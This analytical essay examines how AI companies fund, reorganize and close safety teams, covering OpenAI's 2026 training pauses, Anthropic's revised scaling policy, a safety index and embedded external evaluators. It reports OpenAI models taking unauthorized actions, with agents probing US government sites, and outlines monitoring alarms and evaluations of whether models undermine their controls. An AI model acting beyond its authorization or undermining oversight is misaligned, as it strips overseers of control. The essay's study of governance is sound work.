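Embedding the specialists with the engineers could help with two problems. Managers can ignore a central team's warnings, and the people who write risk assessments may not work closely with the models. The drawback, as The Next Web pointed out, is that regulators, reporters and staff can no longer point to one team responsible for deciding whether to call a model dangerous.

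### Two pauses and a resignation

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed several security incidents in which its models had taken actions the company had not authorized. The slowdowns that followed are the best evidence of how much authority safety work had after the reorganization.

On August 7, about a week after the Preparedness team's reported closure, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability under its framework. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the lower "High" level. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI therefore slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements.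 OpenAI was still applying its written framework after the team's reported closure, but it did not say who had made the decision.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a larger slowdown. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff ran smaller tests. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety. Safety and alignment experiments were to move into the new, more secure computing environments before other research.

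The same document gave the safety, security and research teams a new power to pause work. When monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts these teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This power covers training runs and tests, not releases, and safety staff share it with researchers. The monitoring's computing overhead of about 20% is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023 for research on future problems.

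OpenAI paused training a second time in September. It said that it would resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later dated this pause from September 20 to October 1. Condon reported it as a new decision on September 26, so if OpenAI's dates are right, the pause had lasted most of a week before the public heard of it.

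In the week that training resumed, OpenAI also shelved a launch of Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This was two months after the Preparedness team supposedly disappeared, and it is the clearest case in the record of safety findings stopping a release.

OpenAI then began turning these emergency measures into rules. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called that standard an aspiration. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and public release, with a review before the model moves to each new stage. Advanced training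 takes place without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

In November, OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These arrangements add people who can find problems but do not give them the power to hold back a model.

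David Robinson had resigned by then, after three and a half years at OpenAI and leading the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic published on October 3, two days after the second pause ended, Robinson argued that the problem was OpenAI's broken culture, not a missing rule. Robinson wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care, and should learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesperson said the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and ensuring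 its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson mainly criticized the approach that Altman and Brockman had defended in 2024, calling it trial and error, in which the company looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures grow as models become more capable. The 2026 pauses are consistent with both views, since OpenAI responded forcefully to evidence of danger, but only after its models had already caused trouble.

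### Persuasion as a test

The history of these teams is hard to interpret because people left, budgets moved and reporting lines changed at the same time. A change to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, is easier to interpret. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion from the framework to product policy and kept other risks in the framework.

Under the framework's first version, OpenAI rated its major models for persuasion as well as for abilities such as cyberattack, and it could not release a model that still rated high after safeguards. The revised version kept thresholds for harms that would be severe and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI moved persuasion to its usage rules, which included limits on political campaigning.

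After the change, OpenAI continued to publish reports on influence operations that it had caught using its products. But investigators can close an account only after somebody has started a campaign, while a threshold applies before anyone outside the company can use the model. Persuasion was no longer among the risks that could block a release under the framework. OpenAI's August 2026 list of its leaders for dangerous capabilities covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, but not persuasion.

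Thirteen months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its rule on catastrophic risks, it covered the subject as harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework. It did so for a separate reason, which it called emerging legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The new rule did not simply restore the old one, because its approach was exploratory.

Compared with the team closures, this is a better fit for the argument that justifications matter. Once OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a potential catastrophe, it dropped the part of the work that could delay a release and kept the part justified by product harms. The order of events inside the company is less certain. Leaders may have concluded that persuasion was less dangerous and then changed the rule, or they may have found the threshold inconvenient and then looked for criteria that excluded persuasion. The frameworks set rules rather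 than budgets, so they don't show whether more or fewer people worked on the problem afterwards.

### Explanations and dates

The statements of OpenAI's leaders mostly did not become calmer before they closed teams, which suggests that they did not close them because they had stopped fearing a catastrophe. Altman and Brockman did not play down the danger in May 2024, and that August Kokotajlo, a former employee, said OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and unready for it. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that in December 2025 the company was planning as though each new model could pose a high risk. The dispute over Preparedness arose when the company's concern was probably at its highest. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI cited a call for "extreme caution" by Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist.

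A company that sells AI may have commercial reasons to describe its products as dangerously powerful, so these statements are not conclusive. The pauses are better evidence because OpenAI gave something up to make them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said stopping its most capable models hurt it competitively, and that it has asked for shared limits so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

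In 2024, Altman and Brockman still thought that powerful AI was dangerous, but they preferred testing the models they had to developing theories about later ones. In the terms of the worked example, they kept their estimate of the risk but seem to have lowered their estimate of how much of it Superalignment removed. This explains why Superalignment was more fragile than Preparedness, although both had a catastrophic-risk justification. Superalignment's value depended on a technology that did not exist, while Preparedness tested models that the company was about to sell.

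The loss of a patron also explains much of what happened to Superalignment. Sutskever lost his influence in November 2023, and most of Kahn's sources said that access to computing then got worse, though the stated danger hadn't changed. An explanation based only on belief would not predict that. But one source said the shortage began earlier, and the company's planning supports this, because leaders had announced a large commitment without budgeting a schedule for it. Sutskever's loss of influence probably made a weak arrangement worse, but it can't explain what happened in 2026, more than two years after the board fight.

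Product pressure appears in nearly every account. Leike complained about it in 2024 and Robinson in 2026. In between, CNN (2026) reported that a researcher had resigned over OpenAI's advertising plans. The same article cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and that the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

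Commercial pressure was constant, so it does little to explain why a team closed in one month rather than another. It better explains why OpenAI refused Superalignment's requests for computing power, since chips given to that team could not be used to train or run products. It fits the 2026 pauses badly, because by then OpenAI was willing to delay products. Fear of catastrophe was not its only reason for doing so, since lawmakers were demanding answers about its models and it faced lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users.

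Preparation for a stock listing can explain only the later changes. OpenAI also shut its video app Sora as part of Altman's push to cut side projects, so the reorganization was not limited to safety. A tidier organization chart might please investors, but moving specialists without cutting jobs saves little money, and the slowdowns that followed cost far more than a small team does.

The remaining explanation is that OpenAI embedded its safety specialists in other groups for technical reasons, which is its most natural defence of the 2026 changes. This fits the evidence from 2026, when the specialists stayed, their subjects kept named leaders, and a safety finding stopped a launch soon afterwards. It fits the earlier closures less well. OpenAI also moved Superalignment's members into other groups, but this was different from moving a functioning team closer to the engineers, because OpenAI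 had already denied the team computing power for months and it ended the plan it had assembled them for.

### The parts that survived

| Program | Named team | Task | Resources | Authority to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Closed, May 2024 | Alignment research continued; the four-year plan lost its team | Well short of 20% of computing while it existed; about 25 staff moved | No sign that it had any |
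| AGI Readiness | Closed, October 2024 | Unclear who took over the advice | Unclear | No sign that it had any |
| Mission Alignment | Closed by February 2026 | Disputed, and perhaps not safety work | Seven staff moved | No sign that it had any |
| Preparedness | Disputed since August 2026 | Continued under separate leaders | No reported job losses | The company still delayed Astra; it is unclear who decided |
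| Persuasion rule | Never a team in its own right | Investigations continued; the threshold went | Unclear | Lost in April 2025 |

Named teams were the least likely to survive. Tasks lasted longer if they concerned existing models, so the evaluation of dangerous abilities survived several reorganizations, while a plan for superintelligence with a deadline did not. Superalignment was short of resources even while OpenAI was publicly committed to it. Resources for safety work then rose across the company in 2026, once the danger was no longer hypothetical.

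Authority is the hardest to judge. The company as a whole plainly kept the ability to delay a release, and it used that ability more visibly after August 2026. The rule that slowed Astra predated the reorganization and did not depend on one patron or team. But Altman, as chief executive, could still overrule the advice of safety staff, subject to the board's committee. The only new power OpenAI is known to have given those staff in 2026 was to stop a run or a test after an alarm. It is unknown whether they could have stopped the Astra launch against the wishes of OpenAI's executives.

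## Do leaders' beliefs about catastrophe predict what other companies fund?

OpenAI closed several safety teams while its leaders still said they feared a catastrophe. Comparing other companies is a second way to test whether such beliefs matter. If they do, companies whose leaders fear a catastrophe should run larger and longer-lived programs to prevent one than companies whose leaders doubt it will happen.

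Anthropic's leaders have warned of catastrophe most consistently. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that AI could help people create biological weapons within two to three years. He and three other senior figures at the company signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause in development. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, spent years dismissing such fears.

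These companies rarely publish what they spend on safety. One exception is Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week. Comparisons therefore depend mostly on policies, published tests and what companies say about their own staff.

### The Summer 2026 index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3. It used company documents, research papers, press reports and a 35-question survey sent to all nine companies, five of which answered.

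The institute sorted this evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute put the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them within each area and then across areas.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
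|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |

The index's column on existential safety covers plans and research for AI that could match or exceed people. xAI, whose founder warns of catastrophe, fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta, whose chief scientist had long dismissed the idea, rose from sixth to fourth.

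The index is a poor test of whether beliefs lead to safety work, because its scores partly depend on those beliefs. One indicator measures whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Another gives credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company with worried leaders can score higher without employing more researchers. This makes the rankings of Anthropic and Google DeepMind less informative, but it can't explain why xAI ranked below Meta.

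Disclosure might explain part of that gap. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and finds it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. xAI didn't return the survey for the first time since the first edition, so the reviewers had less information about it. The institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use to its "current harms" area. xAI failed that area, where reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors. Some of xAI's fall may therefore come from the new indicators.

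The institute also campaigns on this subject. When the index came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios noted that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns. Mistral, a French developer that came last, objected that the method penalizes companies that release their models for anyone to adapt. In November the institute published a statement against Anthropic titled *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute had ranked Anthropic first only four months earlier, so its hostility to the industry probably lowers the grades more than it changes the ranking.

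### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

The index's reviewers found no explicit strategy for existential safety at any company. They ranked Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI above the rest because of their longer record of relevant research and their support for outside researchers. The institute's survey asked companies to name their technical safety teams, but the published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind, so that company's safety groups are easier to follow by what they produce than by their size.

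On that evidence, their task has grown. The company has expanded its policy on severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. It told the institute it had fully implemented version 3.1. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, so two companies whose leaders worry about catastrophe made opposite choices about much the same risk. Leaders who share that general fear can evidently still disagree widely about what could cause a catastrophe.

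The authority of Google DeepMind's safety staff is less clear. The reviewers could not tell which body inside the company, if any, can stop a release without executives' agreement.

At xAI, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The company has published a framework, and the reviewers considered some of its threat models and thresholds useful. But it doesn't specify who makes decisions or how crossing a threshold affects whether a model is released. xAI also didn't test whether its models could do AI research. It may employ safety staff outsiders can't see, but they have no visible power over its releases.

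In its survey answers, Meta listed a team in its Superintelligence Labs that handles preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another team that handles AI security. The company had also published a more detailed framework, run more internal and external tests, and offered rewards to people who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta and Google, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave outside evaluators access to their most capable internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. The report examined the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

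Meta still failed on existential safety. Its framework does not disclose its thresholds and gives the board no power over releases. Its work on catastrophic risk has grown from a low base and is distinct from that of its Responsible AI team, which dealt with harm from products.

Meta's leaders could have changed their beliefs, which would explain this growth, since LeCun has left and the company is now trying to build the most capable models. The law could also explain it. According to the index, five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But xAI faced the same deadlines and the reviewers still could not find a team there, so the law seems to explain the frameworks better than the staffing.

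Musk's case also shows why a leader's fear of AI is a weak predictor of what their company funds. Someone who thinks powerful AI is dangerous may conclude that they should build it before anyone less careful does, so the same belief can justify spending on speed.

### How a capability threshold works

Capability thresholds are an attempt to settle in advance what a company will do when its beliefs about a model change. Anthropic published an early version in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy. For biological weapons, the policy worked roughly like this:

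1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving significant help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a weapon.
2. Staff test new models to see how close they are to that ability. From October 2024, Anthropic required them to make a positive case that a model was still far enough below the threshold, because tests chosen in advance could miss new risks.
3. The policy sets out the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs. These include software that blocks dangerous questions and answers, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
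4. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company stops training or holds back the release until they are.

The last step gives safety staff bargaining power. If the company can't release a model without a safeguard, the managers who want the release have a reason to pay for the safeguard. Anthropic (2026) called this an "internal forcing function" and said it had worked. The company began applying its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, in May 2025, and it had developed more accurate blocking software to meet that standard.

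A threshold also means that nobody has to win the argument about catastrophe again for each new model. Leaders have already agreed on what a test result will lead to, so a program could survive the loss of its patron. However, the rule covers only what leaders believe the model can do. They may still change their minds about rivals or about whether a pause would help. They also have to interpret the tests, and they can rewrite the rule.

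Anthropic found the tests harder to interpret than it had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available before such studies finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act.

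### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

As quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic's original policy said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* interprets this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

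Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The plans and recommendations differ most for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor an insider could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, monitoring of all its critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports on the results.

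Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations:

- **It is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have a comparable model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

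If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay. Under the policy, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when commercial pressure to release would be strongest. The old promise would have covered that situation.

Anthropic's main reason was that safety depends on what all developers do. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. It also cited the ambiguity of its tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that a single company might be unable to build. The research organization RAND, for example, has described its highest security level for model weights as "currently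 not possible". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic changed its view of how much good it would do by stopping while other companies continued. None of these reasons is that a catastrophe had become less likely. That view is one of the beliefs behind a catastrophic-risk justification, but it is more about rivals and governments than about AI itself.

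The timing is also consistent with a less generous explanation, that Anthropic made the promise mainly for appearance. Anthropic said it had met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost and was revising the policy before it reached the higher levels. It therefore kept the promise while doing so was manageable and withdrew it before doing so became difficult. But a company that had sincerely concluded that a lone pause would backfire might have done the same.

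### The critics' reply

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. They now expected it to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to weaken their commitments further. On this view, Anthropic helped create the competition it used as an excuse for weakening its commitments.

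Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained instead that Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from existing systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The old promise never did much to address that concern.

Criticism grew in November, when Anthropic was about to go public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It appeared a day before the shares were due to start trading (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

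The center accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) while presenting it to investors as an advantage, of dropping its promise to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Only the first charge bears directly on the amount of safety work, because faster progress leaves safety staff with more to check. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had made a similar complaint, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

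### A weaker promise is different from less work

A company can withdraw a promise to stop and still employ the same people to run the same tests. There is good evidence that Anthropic weakened its promise, but much less that it reduced its safety work.

In the institute's survey that spring, Anthropic listed teams for alignment science, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), red teaming and safeguards. The February policy also created new work. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models, explain any notable change in its safeguards since the last report, and say which of its public safety goals it has missed. It describes those goals as targets, "not hard commitments". In some circumstances it must also let outside experts review a report. The policy did not require a review of the February report, but METR (2026) examined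 the report's argument about AI that automates research, and expected Anthropic to update the public version afterwards.

The named teams and their tasks therefore continued. Little is known about whether their resources grew as fast as the models. Under the policy, one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy does not set an amount.

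The safety staff's authority changed the most, because they lost a rule that could have stopped a model regardless of what competitors were doing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer now decide whether the company's case for going ahead is good enough. If that case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve it. This gives people outside management a say in the situation the old rule would have covered, but they can agree to proceed.

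The institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, and that some had made their rules depend on competitors. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since spoken in favour of a pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

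The leaders of these four companies had quite different histories on catastrophic risk, so their beliefs about it can't easily explain why the companies all moved in the same direction. Competition is a better explanation, because each company loses out if it delays. Meanwhile, most of them expanded their testing or written frameworks, which set them back less than delay would and do not let a competitor get ahead.

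### What evaluators inside a company could see

It is much harder to see from outside a company that a team has lost half its computing power than that a published policy has been weakened, but people working inside might notice. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a group from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff got equipment and desks at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, although it can remove confidential details.

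The first report under this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

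Anthropic's October announcement gives information about computing as an example of what it considers commercially sensitive, which would be a problem for anyone looking for cuts to safety work. METR's staff could see safety's share of computing fall and still be unable to publish the figures. They could at least report that the evidence existed, which is more than outsiders learned about Superalignment while OpenAI was refusing the team's requests for computing.

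OpenAI's agreements, announced in November, are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Apollo, which specializes in AI deception, also has the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research group Transluce, describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. METR and Goodfire also have agreements with OpenAI.

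Sam Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that it had not kept Altman's promise.

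Evaluators could detect the effects of a cut to safety work even without seeing a budget. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, including whether its monitoring covers every use and how it responds to alarming behaviour. If a company quietly reduced its safety staff, the first signs might be gaps in the monitoring or alarms that nobody followed up.

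But an evaluator can't recognize a cut without knowing what the program looked like before. A single six-week visit can show that a team is short of computing power, but not that it had more a year earlier. Repeated visits on the same terms would help. So would informal conversations, in which a researcher might mention a refused request that appears in no official document, but OpenAI's rules make these harder. The evaluators would also probably miss some cuts. OpenAI asked them to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they could do that work well and never learn that a company had closed the team that checks its chatbot's medical advice.

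## Teams set up to prevent harm from products

Between 2020 and 2023, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta each closed or broke up a safety team that worked on products already in use, and Google forced out the leaders of another. If visible harm protects safety work, companies should have kept these teams while they closed others. Such a team should find it easier to defend its budget than a team preparing for a catastrophe, because its staff can point to complaints, news stories and injured users, which a chief executive can understand without knowing about superintelligence.

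### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers and engineers apply the principles for responsible AI written by a separate group, the Office of Responsible AI. A former employee told Platformer that product staff would read the principles and not know how they applied (*Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*). The team also wrote rules where none existed, and created Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagine how a product could hurt people while there is still time to change it. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 employees, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

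In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the decision to the team in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly, and that much of the team would move for that reason. One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, citing the harm the company had already done to society. He refused because "the pressures remain the same", but said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, because more of the work would happen inside product teams.

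The seven who stayed found they were too few to carry out their plans. On March 6, 2023, they joined a video call for a "business critical update" and learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all, as part of layoffs of 10,000 employees.

The recording is unusually good evidence of a motive, because Montgomery was speaking privately to the people who would lose their team. Montgomery gave speed as the reason, and did not argue that Microsoft's products were harmless or that the team had done poor work. A product-harm justification rests partly on the belief that a company has time to wait for testers, and Microsoft's leaders no longer believed this. They also had a lot of money at stake. Microsoft told investors that every 1% of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. The layoffs may explain why the last seven lost their jobs, but most of the team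 had gone five months earlier.

The team had also tried a commercial argument. In 2022 its staff tested Bing Image Creator, which turns a written description into a picture, and found that an artist's name and a medium such as "painting" were enough to produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. In a memo, they warned of harm to artists and of bad publicity that could damage "Microsoft's brand". They proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer artists' work to people who searched for them by name.

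Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither proposal before launching the tool in a few test countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. Even if Microsoft is right, the team that made the argument about the brand did not survive.

### The part of the work that Microsoft kept

The Office of Responsible AI survived. Microsoft said its total investment in responsible AI was still rising and that over six years it had added people to the office and to product teams. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) quotes a spokesperson who said the office reviewed sensitive uses of AI and promoted policies to protect customers.

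This reply could be true even if Microsoft suffered a real loss. The company gave no figures, and a total can rise over six years despite falling in the last six months. The total also combined people who do different jobs. Writing a principle takes different skills from working out with a designer what it means for a search engine. After March 2023 Microsoft still had people writing rules, but it had lost the specialists who turned them into design choices, which makes decoupling more likely.

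Microsoft did not explain why it kept one group and closed the other. The office may have survived because it was useful to customers and regulators, or because it got in the way of fewer launches. Both groups dealt with harm from products, so that justification alone can't explain why only one survived.

### Google, Twitter and Meta

Google's Ethical AI group lost both of its leaders within three months. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Platformer describes her departure as a firing, while Google said she had resigned and that the paper overlooked relevant research. In February 2021 Google fired the other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of taking confidential files out of the company. It put the group under Marian Croak, a vice president who took charge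 of responsible AI research more widely. The group continued its work, but several other senior people left. It had warned about the risks of large language models two years before they became popular.

Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics had more visible results. In 2021 it published evidence that Twitter's photo-cropping software favoured white people's faces over Black people's, and the company changed how it displayed pictures. The team also found that Twitter's ranking of posts amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in most of the countries it studied. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and a week later laid off about half of its staff, including nearly all of this team. Musk said Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. The company did not announce a replacement for the team.

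Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information first reported. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to the development of its main products, and Montgomery had told the team at Microsoft much the same.

In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of product risks, such as privacy risks. Until then, human reviewers had to approve most new features. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from AI software, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still judge new or complicated ones. The reviews therefore continued with much less human work, and product teams gained more control over the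 information used to make each decision.

None of the four companies said it was cutting the work because the harm had stopped. Twitter was short of money, Google was in a dispute with its own researchers, and Microsoft and Meta wanted the staff inside product groups. Four famous cases can't establish that product-harm teams close more often than catastrophe teams, but they show that visible harm is not enough to keep a team open.

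### Why launches, metrics and reorganizations get in the way

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Most product teams were friendly to the ethics staff but often failed to act on their advice. The researchers identified three main barriers.

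The launch schedule was the most direct obstacle. Product managers controlled the time, money and staff a fix would need, and leaders judged them on getting products out. One participant recalled teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Many teams asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when a serious finding would mean rushed work or a delay. Red teamers in China described the same problem to Ren and colleagues.

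This barrier especially hinders product-harm work because that work concerns something the company is about to sell. Research on controlling a future superintelligence can suffer setbacks without delaying a launch, but a tester who finds a week before release that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice is asking a manager to miss the release date.

Companies also set goals in numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had trouble producing numbers of their own. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to find proof that the platform caused real-life harm, strong enough to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by slowing it down. The intern never saw evidence that strong. When staff suggested tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they should aim for 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer.

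Working close to a product makes the downsides of safety work easier to see than its benefits, because companies already track how people use their products. If a safeguard makes people spend 2% less time on an app, the company sees the drop within days, but its figures never show the users who avoided a crisis. Programs to prevent catastrophes can't count the disasters they averted either, but their work is less closely tied to product metrics.

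Frequent reorganizations were the third barrier. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects the company had already tried. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they relied on knowing which engineers would listen and which managers had influence. A team that advises twenty product groups has to rebuild some of those relationships whenever one of the groups is reorganized, even if the team itself is not.

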